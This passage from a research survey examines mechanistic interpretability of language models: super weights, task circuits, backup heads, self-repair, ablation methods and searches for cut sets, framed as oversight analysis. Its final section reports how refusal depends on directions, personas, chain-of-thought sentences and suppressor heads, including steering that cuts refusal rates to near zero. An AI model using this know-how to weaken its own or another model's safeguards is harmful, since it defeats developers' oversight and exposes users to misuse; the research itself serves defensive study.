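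A single parameter, though much smaller than a neuron, can be just as critical. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that removing one parameter, which they call a super weight, can raise a model's perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. According to Apple, whose researchers made the discovery, Llama-7B has exactly one super weight, in a down-projection near the start of the network. If parameters count as parts that can fail, this one is a single point of failure for the whole model. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some larger than the super weight, does little harm.

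The super weight produces one enormous activation, which the residual stream carries through the later layers at a constant size regardless of the prompt. The weight lowers the probability of stopwords, common words such as "the", so removing it makes them much more likely and meaningful words less likely.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the published super weights in five models and confirmed that this damaged all five. Zeroing one weight in Mistral-7B reduced its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions from 80.3 to 25.6 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Zeroing two in OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024, but it still answered 60.5 per cent of the questions correctly, down from 73.3. A model may still assign the highest probability to the right option out of four when it can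 no longer write.

Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest down-projection weights in five other models and saw no effect, which they take as evidence that super weights are not universal. But a weight's size was already known to be a poor guide to its importance, and one of the five models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, collapsed when Qin and colleagues removed 11 of its neurons. The negative result is therefore stronger evidence against searching by size than against the existence of critical parts. It does not settle whether removing some other single weight would break these models.

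Models with other designs have similar weak points. *Sparse Neuron Ablation* tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes images as well as text.

*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that masking four or five neurons in the language part of a vision-language model made its output repetitive or empty, whereas ablating the vision parts only made the model worse at understanding images. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* finds that a very small number of these experts are crucial to the model.

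### Why these sites are poor targets for oversight

A super weight is a real bottleneck, but removing it can't stop a harmful task without also stopping every other task, including refusal. Switching the model off would do the same more simply. The super weight is a cut set of order one in both the fault tree for the behaviour and the separate fault tree for the safeguard. Monitoring it is no more promising, because the activation it produces stays the same size whatever the prompt. An overseer therefore can't use that size to tell what the model is doing.

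Gentler adjustments to the largest weights do not work well either. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest 100 to 8,192 weights of OLMo-1B, its accuracy on the science questions fell from 60.7 per cent to about 25 per cent. Training 4,096 randomly chosen down-projection weights instead raised accuracy to 64.2 per cent.

These sites matter more to an engineer who wants the model to keep working. Yu and colleagues found that developers can compress the other weights more aggressively if they preserve the super weight.

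### Parts that many tasks share

A component can also look specific to one task because nobody has tested it on others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each prompt, they selected the 10 per cent of attention heads and MLP layers with the largest estimated effect. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of its prompts.

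They then ablated each circuit and measured how much accuracy fell on its own task and on the other five. With one method of estimating effects, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits overlapped heavily, largely because they shared the same MLP layers.

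Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task than circuits made of heads and MLP layers. Ablating a task's own neuron circuit harmed performance on that task far more than ablating another task's circuit did. But the important neurons changed from prompt to prompt, and those shared across a task's prompts made up only about 4 per cent of the neurons selected for a typical prompt. The equivalent figure for heads and MLP layers was 78 to 89 per cent. An overseer who ablates whole heads or MLP layers is therefore likely to damage other tasks, but ablating a fixed set of neurons will miss most of the neurons that matter for the next prompt.

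The choice of method also had a large effect. The two methods' circuits of heads and MLP layers for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Li and Subramani removed whole circuits at once, so their results do not show whether any single component is indispensable.

### One edge in one task, four in another

The clearest case of a single critical connection comes from a small artificial task. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 28-layer model, to track a position on a two-by-two grid. Each move changes the row or the column, so the current cell depends only on which moves have occurred. The model also tracks a hidden bit, which depends on the order of the moves. After every move, it writes down the cell and the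 hidden bit.

The task has two versions, which use the same grid but different rules for the hidden bit. The rules come from two eight-element mathematical groups, the quaternion group (Q8) and the dihedral group (D8). For example, making one of the moves twice returns to the original cell in both versions, but the hidden bit returns to its original value in D8 and ends up flipped in Q8.

To test whether the model uses the bit it has written, Shih and colleagues flipped its internal representation at that token, at layer 12, and left the text unchanged. A model that reads the representation should apply the next move to the edited state. Their measure, counterfactual update selectivity, is

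P(next bit follows from the edited state) − P(next bit follows from the original state)

They calculated it only on cases where the two states lead to different bits. It was 0.595 in Q8 and 0.825 in D8, which means the model followed the edit about 80 and 91 per cent of the time, respectively.

They then removed 38 candidate components one at a time. Most were attention edges, which here means the attention from one token to another at a single layer. In Q8, removing the layer-22 edge that connects the current hidden bit to the prediction of the next one lowered the measure from 0.595 to 0.035, a loss of 94 per cent. Removing any other candidate lowered it by no more than about 15 per cent. The result held on a second sample.

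This edge is close to a single point of failure for the effect of the edit, but not for the task. With the edge removed and no edit made, the model still predicted the correct hidden bit about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Shih and colleagues treat this as a reassuring control because it shows that the ablation did not simply break the model. But if an overseer had removed the edge to stop the model from tracking the state, the ablation would have mostly failed.

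In D8, the same edge was again the strongest candidate, but removing it cost only 24 per cent of the effect. Shih and colleagues therefore chose a route of four edges, using the scan and two samples, and tested it on eight more. Removing all four cost an average of 68.7 per cent across the ten samples. The table shows what each edge contributed on the eight later samples, in units of the selectivity measure:

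| Edge to the next prediction | Effect lost when only this edge is removed | Reduction in the route's effect when this edge is left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, from the hidden bit | 0.212 | 0.346 |
| Layer 19, from the move | 0.113 | 0.021 |
| Layer 25, from the hidden bit | 0.078 | 0.039 |
| Layer 23, from the hidden bit | 0.069 | 0.258 |
| All four edges | 0.532 | – |

Removing the layer-23 edge alone does the least damage of the four, but removing it along with the other three does 0.258 more damage than removing those three alone. It acts partly as a backup, and a search that removed one edge at a time would have ranked it last of the four. The route may not be the most damaging group of four. Removing most of the 1,000 random groups did very little, but removing at least one of them reduced the effect more than removing the route did.

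The two versions have the same base model, training method and grid, so an overseer could hardly have guessed which one would depend on a single edge. Looking at how the model stores the bit would not have helped either, because in both versions editing one or two dimensions of the residual stream was enough to flip the bit.

### Heads that remain in place and still fail

A component can fail by contributing nothing, which is the case ablation tests, or by contributing the wrong thing. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) found both kinds of failure in GPT-2 small. They pruned the model by permanently setting some of its weights to zero, then tested it on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Earlier research had traced this task to a circuit of 26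 heads, including name movers, which copy the correct name to the output.

Before pruning, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 94.8 per cent of sentences. Removing the half of its heads with the smallest weights eliminated the name movers, and accuracy fell to 45.7 per cent, close to chance. Removing 30 per cent of the MLP neurons instead left all 26 heads in place, but accuracy fell to 17.7 per cent, so the model usually ranked the wrong name higher. One name mover in layer 9 still copied a name, but damage elsewhere had shifted its attention, with 65 per cent now on the wrong name and 5 per cent on the right one.

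An engineer would enter these as separate basic events, as they would a valve stuck open and a valve stuck closed. The second model would have passed a check that all the known heads were present. Perplexity was also of little use as a warning. It was 74.6 for this model and 140.1 for one that had lost 30 per cent of its heads at random, although the model with the random losses got more names right.

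Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the reversal to the loss of the largest neurons, which they think hold information about names and positions. However, they describe removing the neurons with the smallest weights, so this explanation is doubtful. They also removed about 11,000 neurons at once, so the experiment cannot show which of them the name movers depend on.

### Small sets that are enough

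Researchers can also ask how few components a model needs to produce an answer. *Through the Looking Glass* does this for single predictions in a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, counting each MLP neuron and each channel of an attention head as a component. There are 46,080 of them at each position. The median results for one prediction were:

- 53 components supply 90 per cent of the net push towards the predicted token.
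- Removing the 13 largest contributors changes the prediction.
- Keeping a suitable set of 8, with every other component at that position set to zero, preserves it.

Eight random components did not preserve the prediction in any of 115 cases, and the eight largest contributors preserved it in only 7 per cent. In twelve models from other developers, with up to 7 billion parameters, the sets sufficient to preserve the prediction had between 2 and 16 components. All these sizes are upper limits, because the search may not find the smallest set.

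Removing the top 13 components on the ranked list changes the answer, and removing fewer from the top does not. The 13 therefore form a cut set rather than 13 single points of failure. As with Qin and colleagues' sets, some members may be unnecessary.

A component can also belong to the sufficient set of eight without being necessary, because a different set may be able to produce the same answer. In a fifth of the cases where searches from two different starting points both found a sufficient set, the two sets had no component in common. The predictions in those cases therefore have no single point of failure at that position, unless adding components to a sufficient set can stop it from producing the answer, as in the XOR network.

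The size of a sufficient set also varies between models that perform equally well. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied indirect object identification by patching in the activations of a few heads at the last token from a prompt with a different answer. They called a set of heads sufficient if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer more than 90 per cent of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while five models with the same architecture, trained from different random seeds, needed two each.

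Ten training runs of another small model, Pythia-160m, differed even more, although all ten were at least 91 per cent accurate. One head was enough in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, the smallest set the search found had five heads. At one point within a single run, the best single head carried the answer on 93 per cent of prompts, but by the end of training the best one did so on only 29 per cent, while accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 per cent. An overseer who relies on a particular head would have to look for it again after every round of training.

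In this task, a head might pass the patching test by redirecting the answer and still not be necessary, because backup heads can take over when the name movers fail. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tests the two properties separately in a study of how models choose verb forms, using ablation to test whether a component is necessary and patching between paired sentences to test whether it is sufficient.

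Researchers can show that a set of a given size is sufficient by finding one such set and testing it on enough prompts to establish its success rate. To show that no smaller set is sufficient, they have to rule out every smaller set. In models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues confirmed 220 of 223 claims that a small set was sufficient, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. Ruling out all individual heads took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. Small samples can lead to false claims when a set's success rate is close to the threshold. In GPT-2 small and five related models, when a claim was false by half a percentage point, estimates from 100 prompts supported it 38 per cent of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts still did so 16 per cent of the time.

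## Removing several components at once: backups and self-repair

Researchers have to remove several components at once to find those that make up for one another's loss. They have done this most thoroughly for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small.

### Name movers and their backups

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the 26-head circuit for this task. On 100,000 prompts like the one about Mary and John (where the right answer is "Mary"), GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

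Heads at the second "John" detect that the name has appeared before and pass on its earlier position. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 carry this signal to the last position, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Three name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, then attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. Two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this reduces the penalty for confident mistakes in training.

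Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the heads that contribute most directly to the answer, and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over sentences containing three different names, which keeps the grammar but removes any sign of a repeated name. Eight other heads then had the largest direct influence on the answer, and they called these backup name movers. Only four of the eight closely resembled the originals, and two mostly copied the wrong name.

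*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the backups compensate for the name movers. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while holding the backups at their usual outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the backups' response accounts for part of the recovery.

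The two groups therefore act roughly like an OR gate, and noising one head at a time does not reveal this. No name mover is a single point of failure for the answer, and even the three together are not a cut set.

The published circuit may still leave out components that matter. When Wang and colleagues removed random subsets of its heads from both the circuit and the full model, the two gave similar results. But a greedy search, which added one head at a time to the subset to widen the gap, found subsets whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09 logits, or 87 per cent of the normal logit difference.

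Removing more components can also do less damage than removing fewer. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found that ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating all the heads did less damage on 860 of 1,000 prompts. Removing the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit is intact. Once the circuit is gone, those heads push the output toward the wrong name, so removing them raises the logit difference by 1.08. A trained model can therefore break the monotone rule that links cut sets to path sets, as the XOR network does.

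### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so rewards spare capacity. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for it. (Developers can also train redundancy in deliberately, for example into refusal.)

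McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let the later layers respond. On 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

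To find out why, McGrath and colleagues replaced one layer's output at a time with its value from other prompts and recorded how each later layer's direct effect changed. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. They also studied late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the top answer, an effect they call erasure. These MLPs lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted the answer was removed.

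At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Compensation explained the most variance in the downstream changes at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92 per cent. Nearly all the compensation for that layer came from weaker erasure, so much of the apparent repair did not involve a spare component taking over.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers and factual prompts to single heads and ordinary text. They ablated each head of Pythia-1B across a million tokens of the model's training data and defined self-repair as

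self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair on the 2 per cent of tokens where their direct effect was largest. The self-repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens there was almost none, and on others the model did better without the head.

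Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from other heads or neurons. A transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before scoring the vocabulary. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the rescaling enlarges whatever remains, including other components' support for the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, but they treat the figure as a rough guide.

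Rushing and Nanda also traced erasure to small numbers of neurons. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron made up for 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. Different neurons did the repair on different prompts. When they ablated one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16 per cent of tokens. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

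### Counterweights and the dose law

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. They asked four instruction-tuned models whether short factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in only one attribute, such as the city in which a landmark stands. For each model, they kept the pairs it judged correctly and measured the margin, in logits, between the right and wrong verdicts.

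They used only the weights to list neurons and other directions whose output promotes or suppresses words for truth and falsity. They then ran experiments to identify the one or two neurons per model that account for much of the verdict, which they call the core. The table shows the results of replacing the core's activation with the one it has on the partner statement. Each margin is the sum of the averages for true and false statements.

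| Model | Core neurons | Normal margin | Margin after the swap | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

This is a large effect to be concentrated in one or two neurons out of several hundred thousand. But the margin stayed positive in all four models, so the average verdict was still correct even when the core signalled the opposite. If the top event is a wrong verdict, the core is not a cut set for a typical statement.

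Ahmad and colleagues then varied the core's signal by degrees. They set its activation to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the core's activations on the statement and on its partner, and Δ is the partner's activation minus the statement's. For example, if the core's activation is 6 on the statement and 2 on its partner, then m = 4, Δ = −4 and a(λ) = 4 + 2λ. At a dose of λ = 1, the core keeps its normal value of 6. At λ = 0, its value is 4, which favours neither verdict. At λ = −1, it takes the partner's value of 2.

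At each dose, they measured how much every listed direction downstream of the core contributed to the verdict. The contribution E_r of a direction r is the margin lost when r takes the value it would have on the partner statement, with the core dosed in both runs. A negative contribution means that r opposes the correct verdict. They found that

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The first term, own_r, is what r contributes when the core carries no signal either way. It reflects information that reaches r by other routes, and Ahmad and colleagues fit it separately for true and false statements. The slope γ_r measures how strongly r responds to the core. Directions with a positive slope are relays, which pass on the core's signal, and those with a negative slope are counterweights, which work against it. Both terms are present in the unmodified model, where λ = 1.

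On true statements, a Gemma neuron that promotes the word "wrong" contributes −1.42 in the unmodified model and +0.47 after the full swap. The straight line through these two points has own = −0.47 and γ = −0.95. Ablating the core by moving it to the midpoint removes the γ term, so the neuron's contribution rises by 0.95, from −1.42 to −0.47. On this account, the contribution rises because the neuron always opposes the core's signal and the ablation removes that signal, though someone comparing the model before and after might conclude that the neuron had begun to help.

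Of the 81 directions the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The median error was 9 per cent of a direction's range, and the lines explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. The weights also partly predicted the size of a direction's slope, which had a rank correlation of 0.73 with how closely the direction's input weights matched the core's output weights.

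They repeated the analysis on the name-moving circuit in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

### A switch or a slope

On the older view, a backup is idle until another component fails and then switches on. A head that contributes nothing at λ = 1 and 0.3 at λ = 0 looks like an idle backup, but it also fits the law with own = 0.3 and γ = −0.3. Between these two values of λ, a switch would stay off until the core's signal fell below some level, whereas the law predicts half the change at λ = ½. For the verdict task, the results at half doses support the law, although Ahmad and colleagues accept that another smooth curve might fit as well.

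Evidence from the name-moving circuit points both ways. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, the backups were already contributing 0.57 before any ablation, and their response grew step by step as more name movers were missing. This looks more like a slope than a switch. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found more variety among individual backups:

- Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, three of the four that most resemble name movers, have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present.
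- Head 10.2 has an effect of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 without the name movers, as one would expect of a backup.
- Head 11.2 goes from −0.36 to +0.24, as one would expect of a strong counterweight.

The first three are simply additional name movers, and neither account of compensation describes them.

Ahmad and colleagues show that standing opposition can produce what looks like repair, but their evidence doesn't establish that it is the only explanation, as they claim. They studied one task with a one-word verdict and one circuit in a small model. They also chose directions by the words those directions promote or suppress, so their sample would have missed a backup that isn't clearly tied to particular words. The law holds only between λ = 1 and λ = −1, and the response levels off beyond a full swap. In their task, rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the changes they checked.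 Rushing and Nanda's estimate for ordinary text is much larger, which suggests that some self-repair there has a different cause.

A true backup belongs in a cut set because the behaviour survives while the backup works, but a counterweight may not belong there. With the core at the midpoint, the line for the Gemma neuron still gives a contribution of −0.47, so also removing the neuron would strengthen the correct verdict. An overseer who ablated every component that changed after a first ablation could therefore restore part of the behaviour they wanted to stop.

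### Effects that patching creates

Redundancy makes necessary components look dispensable. Conversely, patching only one direction within a component's activations can make a site look important when the model does not use it.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

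h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The signal passes only through h₃. Unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, while h₂ is dormant: it could change the output but is always zero. Patching along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 3, changes the hidden values from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, the same as if h₃ had been patched. This happens because the patch uses the difference in h₁ between the two runs to change h₂, which activates a pathway that the network otherwise never uses.

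The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names, to try to make the model choose the wrong name. They found the best single direction at two sites using distributed alignment search, the method behind the month-and-offset results in Llama. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. A value above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

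| Site, at the last position | Whole site | Best direction | Best direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons of the layer-8 MLP | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model, but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the part of the direction that cannot affect the output was removed. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. At least three quarters of the dimensions in this MLP's hidden layer are disconnected from the output, which gives an optimiser many ways to find an illusory direction. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to this problem, which is somewhat reassuring for the Llama results.

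Another possibility is that the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel, and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely to be true of every MLP where such directions are found, but Ahmad and colleagues note that other researchers dispute that the effect is an illusion. In either case, an overseer might be able to change the model's behaviour by intervening along such a direction, but that would not show that the behaviour normally depends on that site, or that blocking the site would stop the behaviour.

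### What replaces the missing component

Ablating a component means putting something in its place, and the choice of replacement can change which components look critical. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information that later components need. Spoofing does extra harm by inserting misleading information, which either makes the prompt look like a different one or creates a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

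Optimal ablation aims to minimise spoofing. It replaces a component's output with whichever constant does the least damage on average over the task. The constant carries no information about the individual prompt, so the damage that remains is closer to the cost of doing without the component. Li and Janson compared it with three common methods on the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, again using the task with two names:

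| Method | What replaces the output | Damage to a typical component's task, relative to optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 9.0 times |
| Resample | Its value on a random prompt from the task | 5.6 times |
| Mean | Its average over the task | 3.0 times |
| Optimal | The least damaging constant | 1 |

Suppose a task fails once the damage exceeds 0.5, and optimal ablation of a component causes damage of 0.1. Zero ablation of the same component might cause damage of 0.9, which would make it look like a single point of failure even though the model can do the task without it.

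The ranking of components by importance also depends on the ablation method. Li and Janson used patching from prompts with different names as a reference, because such prompts keep everything else the same. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

The dose scale helps to explain these differences. Fixing the core at a value v amounts to a dose of

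λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

When the neuron's activations are 6 and 2, setting it to zero gives λ = −2, twice as far from the midpoint as a full swap. If another pair of statements gives activations of 4.2 and 3.8, setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −20. Mean ablation gives λ near 0 on average, but λ can be far from 0 when the two activations are close together. The same procedure can therefore remove the signal on one prompt and strongly reverse it on another.

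Zero ablation also tends to interfere most with rescaling. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that rescaling amplified the remaining logits on all the tokens they examined after zero ablation, 98.75 per cent after mean ablation and 90.66 per cent after resample ablation.

Optimal ablation is the best of these for testing whether a model can do without a component, though finding the constant requires a separate optimisation for each component or group. It does not expose backups, because downstream components can still respond to the ablation. An overseer who plans to use a cruder intervention also needs to test that intervention, because its side effects will occur in use too.

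### A search order for larger cut sets

A model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Testing every pair on 100 prompts would take about 50 million forward passes. Gong and colleagues offer a cheaper way to find backups, which requires the analyst to supply a group of components to remove first. They then score each remaining component u by how much more it matters once that group S is gone:

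score(u) = effect of removing u after S − effect of removing u alone

The computation required grows in proportion to the number of components. In the name-moving circuit, a randomly chosen backup outscored a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for ranking by ordinary single ablation. The result depends heavily on which group of heads is removed first. With other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40 per cent, worse than chance.

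A practical search for cut sets of order two and above could combine this score with the tests described earlier:

1. Fix the prompts, the threshold for failure and the ablation method, then ablate every component alone. This takes 1,000 tests and finds all the single points of failure for those prompts.
2. Restore every component alone in a corrupted run, for another 1,000 tests. Components that do much more when restored than when removed are good candidates for the starting group. Head 9.9 adds 2.58 to the logit difference when restored but costs only 0.29 when removed, so a search by removal alone would underrate it.
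3. Remove the starting group and ablate each remaining component again, for about 1,000 more tests. Gong and colleagues' score measures the size of a change in the output and ignores its direction, so the analyst should also check that removing the component harms the behaviour. This excludes counterweights whose removal would help it.
4. Add the highest-scoring components to the group one at a time until the behaviour fails, and repeat the third step whenever the ranking stops being useful.
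5. Test the subsets of the group that caused the failure, to find the smallest that still does. A group of ten has 1,023 non-empty subsets. Testing only the removal of one member at a time is cheaper but can miss a smaller cut set, because the model may not be monotone.

With one or two repeats of the third step, the search takes about 5,000 to 6,000 tests, roughly a hundredth of the number needed to test every pair, and it can find cut sets of order three or more. The shortlist should be long because Gong and colleagues' scores are only weakly correlated with the ranking by directly measured repair. Across twelve other comparisons, covering four kinds of attention head, the scores agreed with measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The search can also miss a cut set unrelated to the starting group, so failing to find one does not show that none exists.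 Any set it finds needs another test on new prompts, alongside random groups of the same size.

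## Refusal of harmful requests: one mechanism or many

Developers usually want their chat models to refuse requests for help with a crime, so any single point of failure in this safeguard is a defect. Researchers have studied refusal more than any other safety behaviour, but they disagree about how many parts of the model it depends on. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in many chat models depends largely on a single direction in activation space, meaning one fixed pattern across the numbers in the residual stream. Later papers trace refusal to a few attention heads, dozens of heads or several directions.

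### From recognising harm to refusing

Models seem to represent harm and refusal separately. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, broke the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B into features and looked for those that influence refusal. They used "refusal features" for those that mattered in all seven categories of harmful request and "harm features" for those that mattered in only some. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by about half in both models. Suppressing random sets of features, each a hundred times larger than the set of harm features, reduced it by only 5 per cent in Gemma and 19 per cent in Llama.

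The refusal features were most active on the chat-template tokens after the request. Software adds these tokens to every conversation to mark where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Like the commas and newlines in other tasks, they can hold information unrelated to their own meaning.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured how much activations vary between prompts at one of these tokens. If λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal direction, the effective number of dimensions is

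(Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

The effective number of directions of variation equals ten if ten directions vary equally, and is close to one if a single direction dominates. It was between 8.6 and 14.7 at the template token in four models, and more than 33 at ordinary tokens in the three models that allow the comparison. Although the template token varies in relatively few directions, it carries more than refusal. In OLMo-3-7B, moral judgements pass through the same token along a direction almost at right angles to the one for refusal. An overseer who replaced the whole vector there would therefore change more than refusal.

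*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) instead finds that the model mainly builds its refusal at the token just after the harmful content. Both results could be right, because a model can build a signal at one position and collect it at another, as it does with the request in retrieval tasks. Neither shows that refusal has to pass through one of these positions.

A refusal can also fail after the model has computed it. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) strengthened a direction that represents a compliant persona in Llama-3.1-8B. The refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts fell from 97.4 to 1.6 per cent. Strengthening the refusal direction in an early layer barely raised the rate, but strengthening it in late layers brought the rate back up to between 43 and 66 per cent. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts in the late layers, where it controls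 whether the model expresses a refusal it has already computed.

In their most striking result, removing the persona signal restored refusal to 96.8 per cent, but they removed it at the same layer where they had added it, which only undid the change. Removing it two layers later restored refusal to 85.9 per cent, while removing a random direction there had no effect. This is better evidence that later layers use the persona signal. The fall in refusals overstates the harm, because only 42 per cent of the replies fully complied. Most of the rest were incoherent or gave only part of an answer.

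### Refusal during a chain of thought

A reasoning model can settle on refusing at any point in its chain of thought, whereas a model that answers immediately has to do so by the start of its reply. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts in four models, and then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain varied much less than answers from all the chains for a prompt, so the text of the chain influences whether the model refuses.

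They then chose 32 prompts per model whose outcome depended heavily on the chain of thought, and regenerated the rest of the text after each sentence. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often settled the outcome. For one request, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98 out of 1. The same sentences had similar effects in a second model trained on the same teacher's outputs. For such prompts, the bottleneck is a sentence in the text, though the opening probably matters less for prompts that the model handles consistently.

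In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome developed more gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that models trained to imitate another model's reasoning may copy the form of deliberation without its full function, but the two models also differ in size. Reblitz-Richardson likewise found that reasoning can change GPT-OSS-20B's decision. The model refused in all seven cases where the chain of thought presented a harmless request as suspicious.

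Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing a single direction weakened refusal less reliably in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. Removing it also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30 per cent of their original value, so the direction is less specific to refusal in these models.

Some reasoning models seem to move towards refusing a harmful request, then away from it, before they finish reasoning. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal from activations and applied it throughout the chain of thought. In poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose, levelled off and then fell sharply at the last few tokens, which close the reasoning section. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on final tokens, so its readings earlier in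 the chain are less certain.

An ablation experiment supports their account. A few attention heads suppressed refusal at the final tokens, and disabling some of them reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10 per cent. The safeguard fails here because these heads suppress it, so removing some of them can restore it.

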